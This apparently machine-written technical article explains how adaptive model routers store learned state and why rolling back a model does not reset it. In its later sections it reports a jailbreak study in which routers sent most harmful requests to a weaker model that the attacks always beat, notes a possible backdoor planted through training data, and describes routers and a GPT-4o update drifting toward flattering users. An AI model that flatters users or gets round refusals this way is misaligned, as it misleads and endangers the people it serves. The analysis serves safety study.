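# Adaptive Routing State and Model Rollback in Compound AI Systems

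## What are adaptive routers, and what does rolling back a model restore?

An adaptive router is the part of an AI product that chooses which of several models answers each request, and it keeps adjusting its choices based on feedback after deployment. Operators sometimes find a fault in one of the models and roll it back, which means replacing it with an earlier version. By then the router has built up a record of how well each model has performed. This record is stored outside the models, so rolling one back does not by itself change the record.

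Products of this sort are compound AI systems, which answer requests by combining several models and other parts instead of relying on one model. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results in AI were increasingly coming from such combinations. Their essay, as republished by AIhub, defines a compound AI system as one that handles AI tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that look up documents) or outside tools. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, credits the term to the essay's original version, a Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post, and adds that training a model further does not make a compound system unless the model is also combined with other parts. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) lists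 multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs as overlapping terms.

The usual reason for putting a router into such a system is money. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, routed requests among three models, of which the dearest cost about 530 times as much per request as the cheapest, and a routine question seldom needs the dearest. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, give the choice a formal shape. For a request q, the router picks the model M with the highest value of

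s(q, M) − λ · C(q, M)

from among the models whose cost C(q, M) stays within a budget B. Here s scores how good the answer will be, and λ sets how heavily cost weighs against quality. Anyone can look up prices. The score is the hard part, because the router normally has to choose before there is an answer to judge. It works from an estimate, and routers differ mostly in where the estimate comes from and whether it ever changes.

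Some large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which an internal router activates only certain parts of the network for each input. Designers train this router together with the parts it selects, and the set of parts stays fixed afterwards. A router between models is separate from the models it selects, so an operator can replace one model and leave everything around it unchanged. Other companies may have built the models, and the pool may change from week to week.

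### Three ways of choosing a model

Many routers are classifiers that developers train before launch. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes RouteLLM, which chooses between a strong, costly model and a weaker, cheap one. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers, to predict how likely the strong model is to win on a given request. Microsoft also trained the router in its Foundry service beforehand, using hundreds of thousands of examples. It releases the router in successive versions and does not store the prompts that pass through it.

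A cascade decides whether to call another model after seeing an answer. It tries a cheap model first, scores the response, and passes the request to another model if the score falls below a threshold. In FrugalGPT, which Moslem and Kelleher also describe, a small language model produces a reliability score from the request and the answer. The models run in a fixed order, each step has its own threshold, and the developers fit both the order and the thresholds once, on past data. Varangot-Reille and colleagues point out that a hard request may require several answers before the user gets one, which adds cost and delay.

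Bandit routers learn while in use. A bandit is a learning method that picks one option at a time and observes only that option's result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which look identical but pay out differently. The options are therefore called "arms", and in a router each arm is one model in the pool. Slivkins's closest example to routing is a news website that shows each new visitor one headline, records whether the visitor clicks, and chooses headlines to get as many clicks as possible over time.

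Working products often mix these methods. For instance, a classifier may make the first choice, and a threshold rule may then decide whether to escalate.

### One request through a bandit router

When a user types a question into a product that runs Taberner-Miller's router, a small language model first turns the text into a list of numbers. Requests with similar content get similar lists. The router compresses this list to 25 numbers and appends a constant, making a vector of 26. Designs vary a good deal at this step. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a company that makes a router, describes a router that uses 424 numbers. The same small language model produces 384 of them, and the other 40 describe features such as length and formatting.

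For each model in the pool, the router keeps a statistical summary of past requests and their results (the next section gives the formulas). It combines each summary with the new request's vector to score the model. In Taberner-Miller's design, the score is the quality that past results predict for a request like this one, plus a bonus for uncertainty, minus a penalty for cost. Only the model with the highest score receives the request and answers it.

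The router then receives feedback on the answer. Another language model may grade it, the user may rate it, or the product may check whether the task succeeded. In an example from LiteLLM's *Adaptive Router* documentation, the user ends a coding session with "perfect, that worked. thanks!", and that message is enough to change the estimate. Bao and colleagues calculate a single number by starting with a quality score between 0 and 1, then subtracting up to 0.4 for cost and up to 0.3 for slowness. They subtract more if the provider refused the call for exceeding a rate limit or the output was malformed. A summary built from such numbers therefore reflects the cost, speed and reliability of the service as well as the model's ability.

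Finally, the router adds the result to the summary of the model that answered, which slightly changes the scores for the next request. This update can be delayed. Taberner-Miller's router stores each request's vector so that it can still use a human rating that arrives hours later.

The uncertainty bonus sometimes makes the router choose a model that looks worse. Suppose model A has a predicted quality of 0.80, based on thousands of similar requests, and model B has 0.75, based on a dozen. If the router always chose the higher prediction, B would never get another request, even if its low score came from bad luck in the first dozen. So the router adds a bonus that is larger when there is less evidence, perhaps 0.01 for A and 0.10 for B. B now scores 0.85 against A's 0.81, so it gets the request, and its bonus then shrinks a little. Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration,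 and choosing the one that looks best on present evidence is called exploitation. The router has to divide its requests between the two.

Bao and colleagues also tried three alternatives to a bonus. One sent a small random share of requests to any model, regardless of its score. Another made every model take a minimum number of requests before the scores counted. The third was Thompson sampling, in which the router draws a random plausible value for each model's quality, with a wider spread where it has less evidence, and picks the model with the highest value.

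Exploration is necessary because the router receives an answer only from the model it selects. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with full feedback, which an investor gets because the prices of all stocks are visible, including those the investor didn't buy. To give a router full feedback, the operator would have to send every request to every model. With ten models, the operator would pay for ten answers to each request when the user needed only one.

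Before launch, developers sometimes do run every prompt through every model. Bao and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts through all ten models in their pool to build a complete table of results. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that most routers are trained on complete tables like this, then deployed where only the chosen model's result comes back. After launch, the router's data on each model depends on which requests it sends to that model. A model that receives no requests produces no feedback, so no new result can show that a low estimate of it is wrong.

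### Frozen and updating routers

A router can choose a model and return its answer without updating its estimates afterward. Bao and colleagues built theirs to run with or without the update. In frozen mode, the estimates stay as they were at the end of training, and the router drops the uncertainty bonus and sends each request to the model with the highest predicted reward. In continued-update mode, the router applies the bonus and uses each result to update the summary of the model that produced it. They note that this mode can follow changes in the world but adds some variation in service while the router experiments.

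In the stricter sense, a router is adaptive only if feedback keeps changing its choices after deployment. Names and descriptions are a poor guide to whether a router does this. The version that Bao and colleagues entered on a public leaderboard is called OrcaRouter-Adaptive, but it was frozen throughout that evaluation. Wei and colleagues trained their router with a bandit method, showing it only the chosen model's result, but once deployed it picks whichever model its finished training gives the highest probability. Microsoft writes that its router "adapts as models evolve", but under that heading it describes broader training data, new versions and recalibration when a customer changes the pool.

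Whether a router is frozen or updating largely determines what a model rollback restores. If the operator leaves a frozen router untouched while one model goes from version 1 to version 2 and back, the router's estimates don't change, so it works with the restored version 1 exactly as it did before. If the operator retrained the router for version 2, this is no longer true, but there is still a dated release of the router to go back to. An updating router has no such release, because its routing state, meaning everything it has accumulated that affects its later choices, changed request by request as it took in version 2's results, without anyone issuing a release.

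### What a rollback leaves alone

In ordinary software, rolling back means running an earlier version of a program again because the current one has gone wrong. Heroku, a company that hosts other companies' applications, has a rollback command that creates a new release by copying the program and configuration settings of an older one. The command does not roll back any "state stored in add-ons or externally" (add-ons are attached services such as databases), and customers are responsible for reconciling that state with the restored program. Heroku advises customers to use the command only when necessary, and as a temporary fix.

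Cloudflare's *Rollbacks* documentation similarly warns that rolling back a program does not change the resources connected to it, and that errors may occur if the structure of the data has changed between the two versions. Cloudflare blocks the rollback in a few cases, such as when the older version depends on a storage bucket that no longer exists.

Caches store earlier results for reuse, and hosts handle them differently when code changes. WordPress VIP, a host for large websites, does not clear saved database objects or page responses when code is deployed, because clearing everything at once can slow a busy site (WordPress VIP, *Code deployment and cache clearing*, 2024). Vercel gives each deployment its own cache key, so a new deployment does not affect the copies that belong to an old one. An operator who returns to earlier code may therefore find copies made by the newer code on WordPress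 VIP but not on Vercel.

Leaving stored data alone during a rollback makes sense for records such as customer orders, which remain valid after a shop withdraws the faulty checkout page that collected them. But a router's estimate of how well a model writes code, if it is based on the withdrawn version's answers, still describes that version after the rollback. A check on data structure, of the kind that guards against errors after a rollback, would not detect this problem, because an estimate of 0.62 has the same format whichever version produced it.

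LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from many providers, has an adaptive router, still in beta, that keeps its quality estimates in an ordinary Postgres database and loads them each time it starts. If an operator restores an older model and restarts the software, the router still has the estimates from before the restart. Without a database, the router loses everything it has learned at each restart, so the same procedure would also clear its estimates.

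Rollback here means component rollback, in which the operator restores one model to an earlier version and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, including the router's estimates of how well each model performs. Suppose a support assistant has two models, A and B, and its router sends most billing questions to A. On Monday, A's developer replaces it with a version that handles billing badly. Users complain, the router's estimate of A's performance falls, and by Thursday most billing questions go to B. The operator then restores the old A. Both models are the same as they were on Sunday, but a customer who repeats Sunday's question may well get an answer from B. Similarly, if a new version does unusually well before a rollback, the restored version can receive more requests than its own performance justifies.

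This difference, called carry-over, is the part of the system's behaviour after a component rollback that is due to state the rollback did not restore. Some of it may be harmless. Between Monday and Thursday, B answered far more billing questions than it otherwise would have, and what the router learned about B in that time may be accurate.

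## What does an adaptive router store about each model?

The record an adaptive router keeps about each model, which survives a rollback, is usually small. Some routers store two numbers per model, and others store a table of a few thousand. The router adds each new result to these running totals and chooses models using only the totals, so its estimates don't contain the requests or answers behind them.

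### Success and failure counts

Thompson sampling, in which a router draws a random plausible value for each model's quality, can run on a count of successes and a count of failures. vLLM Semantic Router's *Thompson Sampling Selection*, a documentation page for an open-source router, gives the formulas:

α = prior successes + observed successes

β = prior failures + observed failures

A prior is a starting belief, expressed here as imaginary results that the router counts before any real ones arrive. By default, vLLM Semantic Router gives each model one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes every success rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible. An operator can choose a stronger prior, such as ten of each. After ten real failures and no real successes, a model's estimated success rate is 1/12, or 8%, with the default prior and 10/30, or 33%, with the stronger one.

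Together α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far. Its mean and variance are

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

The mean is the router's best estimate, and the variance shrinks as results come in. For each request, the router draws one number at random from each model's curve and picks the model with the highest draw. Suppose an established model has 90 successes and 10 failures, and a newcomer has 3 successes and 1 failure. With the default prior, their means are 0.89 and 0.67, but the newcomer's curve is wide enough that its draw is higher on about one request in ten.

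After feedback, the router adds 1 to the chosen model's α for a success or 1 to its β for a failure. These counts don't preserve the order of the results. A hundred successes followed by fifty failures produce the same α and β as the same results in a random order, so a model that broke yesterday can have the same record as one that was always mediocre.

### A matrix and a vector

If the router keeps a single pair of counts for a model that writes good code and bad poetry, it has one average for both. It can instead sort requests into types and keep a separate pair of counts for each type. It can also use LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound), which learns how the reward depends on the numbers that describe each request. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine and colleagues) proposes treating routing as a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner receives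 a description of the request before it chooses a model.

For each model, LinUCB keeps a square matrix A and a vector b. If d numbers describe a request, A has d rows and d columns, and b has d entries. In the simplest version, A starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b starts with zeros only. When the model answers a request with description x and earns reward r, the router updates both:

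A ← A + x xᵀ

b ← b + r x

Here x xᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in x. Roughly speaking, A holds what kinds of request the model has answered, and b holds how well those answers went. The score for a new request x is

score = xᵀ A⁻¹ b + c √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

The product A⁻¹ b is a list of weights, one for each number in the description. The first term applies those weights to the new request to predict its reward. The second term is the uncertainty bonus, and c sets how much the router explores.

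For example, a router might describe each request with two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 for coding questions and 0 for everything else. If a model has answered ten coding questions with a total reward of 9 and ten other questions with a total reward of 5, its matrix A has the rows (21, 10) and (10, 11), and b is (14, 9). The weights, A⁻¹ b, are 0.49 and 0.37, so the router predicts a reward of 0.49 for an ordinary question and 0.49 + 0.37 = 0.86 for a coding question. These predictions are slightly lower than the plain averages of 0.5 and 0.9 because A starts with ones on its diagonal, which pulls the estimates toward zero. The bonus for a coding question has fallen from 1.41 times c before the first answer to 0.30 times c.

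In this example, the router stores six numbers instead of twenty requests. Real request descriptions are longer, and the matrix A grows with the square of their length. With the 26 numbers per request that Taberner-Miller's router uses, A and b together contain 702 numbers per model, or about 5.6 kilobytes at eight bytes each. With 424 numbers, the length Bao and colleagues chose, the same method would need about 180,000 numbers per model, or 1.4 megabytes. By comparison, the weights of a model with eight billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

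### Budgets, clocks and conversations

Routers also store values that affect choices without estimating any model's quality. One is a budget multiplier, the λ that weighs cost against quality in the routing score. An operator may fix λ by hand. An operator who sets a ceiling B on average cost per request can instead let the router adjust λ after each request, whose actual cost is C:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − B))

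The step size η is a small constant. If the ceiling is 1 cent and η is 0.1 for each cent of overspending, a request that costs 4 cents raises λ by 0.3, and one that costs half a cent lowers it by 0.05. The whole pool shares one λ, so a faulty release that writes very long answers can push traffic away from every expensive model. Rolling back the release stops the overspending but doesn't reset λ, which falls only as requests that cost less than the ceiling arrive.

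A second such value is the time of last use. Some routers multiply old evidence by a forgetting factor, a number just below 1, so that it counts for less over time. The router can record when it last updated each model and apply all the missed shrinking at once, which avoids shrinking every model's matrix on every request. With a factor of 0.99 and fifty requests since the last update, it multiplies A and b by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The predicted reward doesn't change, since both shrink together, but the uncertainty bonus rises by 29%, which makes the router more likely to try the neglected model.

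The third is the session assignment, which ties a conversation to a model. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* explains that providers cache the start of a long conversation for each model, so switching models wastes that cache, and that some providers return errors when they receive a history that another model produced. LiteLLM's session assignment is off by default. When an operator turns it on, the router stores the name of the model that handled the first turn and keeps it for an hour. Each later turn restarts the hour, so a busy conversation can stay with one model all day.

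LiteLLM has since added a second kind of assignment. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router Feature History*, from version 1.103.0 a session returning to a difficulty tier reuses the model it had there before, if the deployment affinity setting is on. That setting has been on by default since version 1.97.0. The router shares these choices among its running copies through Redis, a fast data store. If a faulty release caused a conversation to switch models, assignments like these can keep it on the new model after the rollback, regardless of the current quality estimates.

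### What LiteLLM's router keeps

In its original form, LiteLLM's adaptive router used Thompson sampling with separate counts for seven types of request: code generation, code understanding, technical design, analytical reasoning, writing, factual lookup and a general category. A pool of two models therefore had fourteen estimates, one for each model and request type. The estimates also reflected the operator's opinions. LiteLLM says that for roughly the first ten requests per model, the router relies on the quality tiers the operator has declared. In its sample output, a model labelled "smart" has an estimate of 0.95 for analytical reasoning before any observations.

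*Litellm adaptive routing* (krrish-berri-2, 2026), draft code proposed on GitHub on April 19, 2026, stores a router name, request type, model name, α, β and the number of samples in each database row. Updates come from signals in the conversation, such as apparent satisfaction, failure or a model repeating itself. The code detects these signals with text patterns, without using another model to judge the answer.

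An automated review of the draft found several faults in how it saved this state. The code wrote the counts to Postgres but never loaded them at startup, so a restart would have discarded everything. Two copies of the program saving the same cell at once could lose one copy's results. The saved rows also left out the prior, which would have distorted estimates based on few observations once loading worked. The draft's failure to load the counts contradicts LiteLLM's documentation from the same month, which describes the estimates as loaded on startup.

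LiteLLM also documented a hard cap of 200 observations per cell, with no decay. Once a cell is full, a router can either rescale the old counts to make room for each new result, so the estimate keeps changing, or drop new results, so the estimate freezes. According to the review, the draft dropped new results by design and without warning.

In July 2026 LiteLLM merged this router into a broader product. *Auto Router v2* (Dholakia, 2026) describes a system that first sorts each request into one of four tiers, from simple questions to hard reasoning. An operator can put several models in a tier and switch on Thompson sampling to choose among them. The system also now credits feedback, such as a user writing "thanks!", to the model that served the previous turn, even if the router has chosen a different model for the current one.

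Dholakia's announcement doesn't mention the cap, decay or where the new router keeps its evidence. The feature history lists no change to the cap or decay through version 1.104.0 (October 3, 2026). This is weak evidence that the April rules still apply, since a feature list can omit small code changes. The history does list a fix to "preserve bandit priors across restarts" in version 1.102.0, which LiteLLM (2026) dates to September 19. The wording fits the missing prior in the April draft and implies that at least some of the router's state now survives a restart.

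LiteLLM also sells a routing method that does not learn from the operator's traffic. Lo's *Introducing AutoRouter Heuristic v2* describes tables of success probabilities that the company calibrates on graded responses before release. For each request, the router estimates how likely each tier is to succeed and picks the first tier whose estimate reaches 75%. The tables describe tiers, and the operator assigns models to each tier, so rolling back a model leaves the tables unchanged, as it does with any frozen router.

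### What Zeph and vLLM Semantic Router keep

Zeph (2026) is an open-source AI agent that can route among several providers, each a named entry in its settings that points to a model. For Thompson sampling, it stores an α and a β for each provider in a JSON file in the user's home directory. Zeph reads the file when it starts and writes it when it shuts down, so if several copies run at once, the last to shut down overwrites the values the others saved. Zeph does not decay α and β over time. When it loads the file, it caps each at a billion, which guards against corrupt files but is far too high to limit the evidence that builds up in ordinary use.

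Zeph's *Adaptive Inference* defines a success as a provider returning a response and a failure as an error, so the counts don't measure the quality of the answers. Zeph records the success when the response begins to arrive, so even an answer that breaks off halfway counts as one. A rate-limit refusal counts as two failures. If a release answered promptly but badly, its provider would still accumulate successes, and the model restored by a rollback would inherit little penalty. If the release kept crashing, the provider's estimate would fall, and the restored model would inherit the lower estimate. Optional features can also take quality into account. One compares successive responses and penalizes a provider whose answers become incoherent, but Zeph discards that information at every restart.

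Zeph also offers a LinUCB router modelled on Panda and colleagues' method. Its reward is a quality signal minus a cost penalty, so bad answers do affect its record. By default, it describes each request with 64 numbers, stores 4,160 numbers per provider, and multiplies past observations by 0.99 at each request. Zeph saves the matrices containing the stored numbers in a second file. When loading the file, it checks that the matrices have the expected dimensions and starts afresh if they don't. Replacing a model doesn't change the dimensions, so the old matrices pass the check.

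vLLM Semantic Router keeps the plain pair of counts for each model. The product sends it a rating of 1 or −1 for an answer, along with the model's name. Decay is available but off by default, and the documentation recommends it where model quality changes. An operator can also turn on separate counts for each user, so that the router learns individual preferences. A thousand users and three models then make three thousand pairs. If one model has a bad week in such a system, only the users who received its answers that week have altered records, and two customers with the same question may go to different models after the rollback.

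### Filing by name or by version

All three products store their evidence under a name and have no separate field for the exact version of the model. In LiteLLM, the operator chooses the name, and a different setting specifies which model it refers to. Zeph works the same way. An entry in its sample settings has the name "claude" and the model "claude-sonnet-4-6", and Zeph stores its counts under "claude". If an operator changes the model but keeps the name, the new model starts with all of the old model's results. vLLM Semantic Router uses model names such as "gpt-4".

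If a router stores results under a model's name, all versions with that name share one record. Suppose version 1 of a model has 135 successes and 15 failures on coding questions, a success rate of 90%. Version 2 replaces it and has 20 successes and 30 failures, a rate of 40%, before the operator rolls back to version 1. The record now has 155 successes and 45 failures, so the router's estimate for version 1 is 77.5% before any prior, which matches neither version's actual rate. Because the record contains only totals, the router can't use it to separate the two versions' results. LinUCB's matrix and vector are also sums, so they have the same problem.

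If a cell stops accepting results at 200, as in LiteLLM's April draft, this one is now full. Even if version 1 answered the next thousand coding questions perfectly, the estimate would stay at 77.5% until someone reset it. If version 1 had instead filled the cell before the release, version 2's failures would never have entered it. The router would have kept sending coding questions to the faulty version, but the rollback would have left no carry-over in that cell.

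An operator can keep each version's evidence separate by putting the version in the model's name. Some providers offer dated names for this purpose. Dholakia's sample configuration uses the dated name "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001" for the model that classifies requests, but lists the same model without a date in the pool where the router learns. With a dated name for each version, version 2's failures go into a separate record, and version 1's record stays at 135 and 15.

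Whether that record is still there after the rollback depends on the software. When the draft of LiteLLM's router loads its database, it skips rows for models no longer in the pool but doesn't delete them, so a restored model would get its old counts back. Zeph deletes the counts of any provider the operator has removed from the settings, so a restored model would start again from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Keeping a separate record for each version also has a drawback in ordinary use, because every new release starts without evidence, even if the only change is a minor fix.

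## In what sense is the stored state a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a router, the situation is a request and the action is a choice of model. Those probabilities depend on the routing state as well as the router's code. In the earlier example of Thompson sampling, the router chose the newcomer about one time in ten. If someone swapped the two models' counts, the same code would choose the newcomer about nine times in ten. The routing policy is therefore the code and the routing state together, and feedback can change the policy without changing the code.

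### What a rollback resets

For a single request, the system's behaviour is a weighted average of its models' behaviour. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, m for a model and s for the routing state. The chance that the system gives answer y is

P(y | x, s) = Σ π(m | x, s) · p(y | x, m)

The sum runs over all the models in the pool, where π is the chance that the router picks model m, and p is the chance that model m, once picked, gives answer y. Statisticians call this a mixture. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the simplest kind in a chat app, where each of three models had a one-in-three chance of writing the next reply. In an adaptive router, the weights π depend on the prompt and on past feedback.

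A component rollback restores p for one model. It leaves s alone, so π keeps whatever values the feedback has given it.

Take an invented example. A health product has two models and receives many questions about medicine doses. Model A gives unsafe advice on 2% of them and model B on 10%. Before a bad release of A, the router sent A 80% of these questions. After the rollback it sends A only 50%, because its estimate of A is still low. If the router ignores differences among dosing questions, the system's rates of unsafe advice are

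before: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

after: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%

Out of 10,000 dosing questions, 600 now get unsafe advice, up from 360. An engineer who tests the two models separately will find unsafe-advice rates of 2% and 10%, the same as before the release.

The formula also limits how large such a change can be. Suppose every model is back to its old version, and take any set of answers, such as all the unsafe ones. The change in the chance of getting an answer from that set is

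Σ (π_new(m) − π_old(m)) · p(m)

where p(m) is the chance that model m gives such an answer to this prompt. Some models have gained share and others have lost it. The shares always add up to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss. Call this amount D. The change is largest when the models that gained share always give an answer from the set and the models that lost share never do, and in that case it equals D. So behaviour on a prompt can differ from before by at most D, which mathematicians call the total variation distance between the old and new routing choices. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in share.

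In the dosing example, D is 0.3, so the chance of unsafe advice could change by at most 30 percentage points. This limit is far above the actual change because it also has to hold when one model always gives unsafe advice and another never does. If we know the highest and lowest p(m), we can get a tighter limit by multiplying D by the gap between them. Here that gives 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, which equals the actual rise from 3.6% to 6.0%.

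### Why traffic shares can mislead

The limit applies to one prompt at a time, and averages over many prompts can hide a change. Suppose half of all dosing questions concern adults and half concern children. Model C gives unsafe advice on 2% of the adult questions and 10% of the child questions, and model D does the reverse, so each has an overall rate of 6%. If the router sends adult questions to C and child questions to D, the system's rate is 2%. If it does the opposite, the rate is 10%. Each model gets half the traffic in both cases, so a dashboard of traffic shares would show no change.

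Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) make the general point in *False Floors*, a study of routers meant to improve safety. If an operator mixes models in fixed proportions, the expected harm always lies between that of the best model and that of the worst. A router that chooses a model based on the request can cause less expected harm than the best model or more than the worst.

They also show that a router's extra harm, compared with always using one fixed model, exactly equals the share of requests it sends elsewhere times the average difference in harm on those requests. The same formula compares a router before a release with that router after a rollback. In the first dosing example, 30% of questions moved and each move added 8 points of risk on average, so risk rose by 2.4 points overall. In the second, every question moved and risk rose by 8 points. To measure the effect of carry-over, an operator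 therefore needs to know which requests changed models and how the two models perform on those requests.

Some routers, such as LinUCB, always choose the model with the highest score. For a given prompt and state, such a router chooses one model with probability 1, so changing the state either leaves the prompt's model the same or replaces it with another.

### Is it a hidden policy?

It is reasonable to call the stored state a hidden policy, because it determines which requests lead to which choices, is learned, and can change without anyone reviewing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four kinds of check that the company runs on new versions of ChatGPT models: tests on fixed datasets, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and small trials with users. In LiteLLM's adaptive router, by contrast, a user's thanks changes an estimate directly, and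 the documentation describes no review before the change.

The case against calling the stored state a policy starts from the mixture formula. On a single call, the state can change only the probability that each model answers. If no model in the pool would ever give a certain answer to a prompt, no set of counts will make the system give it. Operators can also inspect the state. LiteLLM provides an address that lists the current quality estimate for each model and request type, along with the number of observations behind it, and each response carries a label naming the model that produced it. A person can read all fourteen estimates for a pool of two models in a minute, which is impossible with the billions of weights in a language model.

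But the operator can't tell from the estimates alone how questions will be routed. If A's estimate on factual questions is 0.62, how many of those questions it gets also depends on B's estimate, the number of observations behind each estimate, and the weight the operator has given to cost. To work out the rate of unsafe advice, the operator would also need each model's own rate. The state and code together are accurately called a policy, but that policy is hidden only where nobody looks, or where people read the estimates without checking the choices that follow from them.

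Routing only changes how often each model answers, which is reassuring if the models are similar. If they differ a lot, changing the routing can matter more than most changes to a model. The clearest figures come from a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

### Routers that sent harmful requests to the weaker model

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) built a benchmark called DSC (diverse, simple and categorized) to test whether routers respond to a request's difficulty or only to its subject. It includes easy programming problems, arithmetic, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions and 50 harmful requests. They ran the harmful requests in three forms: as plain text, with an added string of characters that an automated search had found to weaken refusals, and rewritten to be persuasive.

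Most of the experiments used a version of RouteLLM, the router trained on people's votes, to choose between GPT-4o, the stronger model, and a smaller one. The router sent all of the benchmark's simple arithmetic and coding questions to GPT-4o, although the smaller models could answer them equally well. Depending on the form of the attack, it sent between 84% and 98% of the harmful requests to the small model, Mistral-7B. For plain text, it sent 98% (another tally in the paper gives 96%).

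The attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded every time. GPT-4o resisted all the plain requests and all those with added characters, though 60% of the persuasive ones succeeded. For plain requests, the mixture formula then gives

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%

If GPT-4o had handled all of the same requests, the success rate would have been 0%. So the routing policy accounts for nearly all of the difference between a system that refuses plain harmful requests and one that answers them. If an adaptive router learned a policy like this, rolling back either model would leave the policy in place.

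Two other routers that had learned from votes sent 8% and 48% of plain harmful requests to the stronger model. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon. One chose between two Llama models and sent 69% of harmful requests to the larger. The other chose between two Claude models and sent only 10% to the stronger one. We can't tell how much harm that did without knowing how often each Claude model refuses.

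Subject matter seems to explain many of the choices. When Kassem and colleagues added words about mathematics or programming to requests on other subjects, 98% of those requests switched models on average. Of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. The researchers suggest this could be a backdoor, a weakness that someone can plant through the training data. A more ordinary explanation is that people who ask for something harmful vote for the model that provides it, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

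All five routers had finished learning before the test, so the results show what a routing policy can do but don't measure carry-over. The models are also old, and a current pool may not contain one as easy to attack as Mistral-7B.

### Tasks that take many calls

An agent is a program in which a model uses tools to work through a task over many calls. The mixture formula still describes each call, but the prompt now contains the results of earlier calls. *TwinRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark for routers in agents, defines the router's input as everything so far, including earlier replies, tool outputs and half-finished code. If the router picks B on the third call where it used to pick A, the fourth call begins with a different prompt. The limit for a single call compares the old and new routing choices on the same prompt, so it does not cover the rest of the task.

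A result in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on training simulated robots and game players, shows how quickly small differences can add up. Suppose the old and new policies differ by at most α in any situation, measured by total variation distance, and both runs use the same random draws as far as possible. The chance that they have made different choices at least once in t steps is then at most

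1 − (1 − α)^t

With α at 0.3, as in the dosing example, the upper limit is 30% for one call, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Many of the differences might be harmless, but a limit of 97% rules out very little.

Session assignments reduce this problem. If the router chooses a model once and keeps it for the whole conversation, the conversation counts as a single action, and the limit for a single call applies to it. This assumes that users and tools would respond to each model as they did before.

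When models do take turns, the result can fall outside the range of what each model achieves alone. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 three-turn conversations in which each turn added instructions about format and content. One model handled the first two turns and another wrote the last. Alone, GPT-5-nano satisfied every instruction in 33.3% of conversations and Qwen-2.5-72B in 34.3%. When Qwen started and GPT-5-nano finished, the figure was 45.5%. Lu and colleagues found something similar in their chat app, where users spent more time with the random mixture than with any of its three models alone.

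Switching models can also fail to fully undo a bad start. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 real software problems and changed the model partway through. On the problems where a switch occurred, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over from Haiku, the pair solved 69.2%, closing 47% of the gap between their solo scores. A pair of GPT models closed only 36% of the gap. When the researchers deleted the weaker model's messages but kept its code changes, these figures rose to 64% for the Claude pair and 84% for the GPT pair, which suggests that the messages had made the stronger model less effective.

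Ganz and colleagues' results suggest how carry-over could affect an agent, although they didn't test a router or a rollback. If a router still starts tasks on the weaker model after the stronger one has been restored, and switches only when a task goes badly, the restored model will have to work from a poor start. Tests of the restored model on its own would not detect this.

### What the feedback selects for

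A router's feedback signal determines which models gain share. Suppose two models give equally accurate advice, but one flatters users. Users thank the flatterer after 33% of its answers and the other model after 30%. Given enough traffic, a Thompson sampling router that counts thanks as success and everything else as failure will send nearly all requests to the flatterer, even though nobody has trained a model to flatter or decided that the product should. With less evidence, the outcome depends partly on luck. If the router stopped counting at 200 answers per model, the cap in LiteLLM's documentation, the flatterer would finish ahead only about three times in four.

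No published experiment seems to have tested whether an adaptive router drifts toward flattering models in this way, but there is good evidence that people rate flattering responses more highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read an AI's response to a personal conflict. In the second, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. In each experiment, some participants got an AI that endorsed the user's actions and others got one that didn't. Participants in both experiments rated the endorsing responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again. The endorsing responses also made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. A router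 that learned from their ratings would have favoured the endorsing AI despite this effect.

Companies have already used this kind of evidence to choose between versions of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial liked it. It began rolling the update back three days later. Training had also played a part, since the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. A router that learned from user approval could have raised its estimate for GPT-4o during those days, and the restored version would then have inherited the higher estimate.

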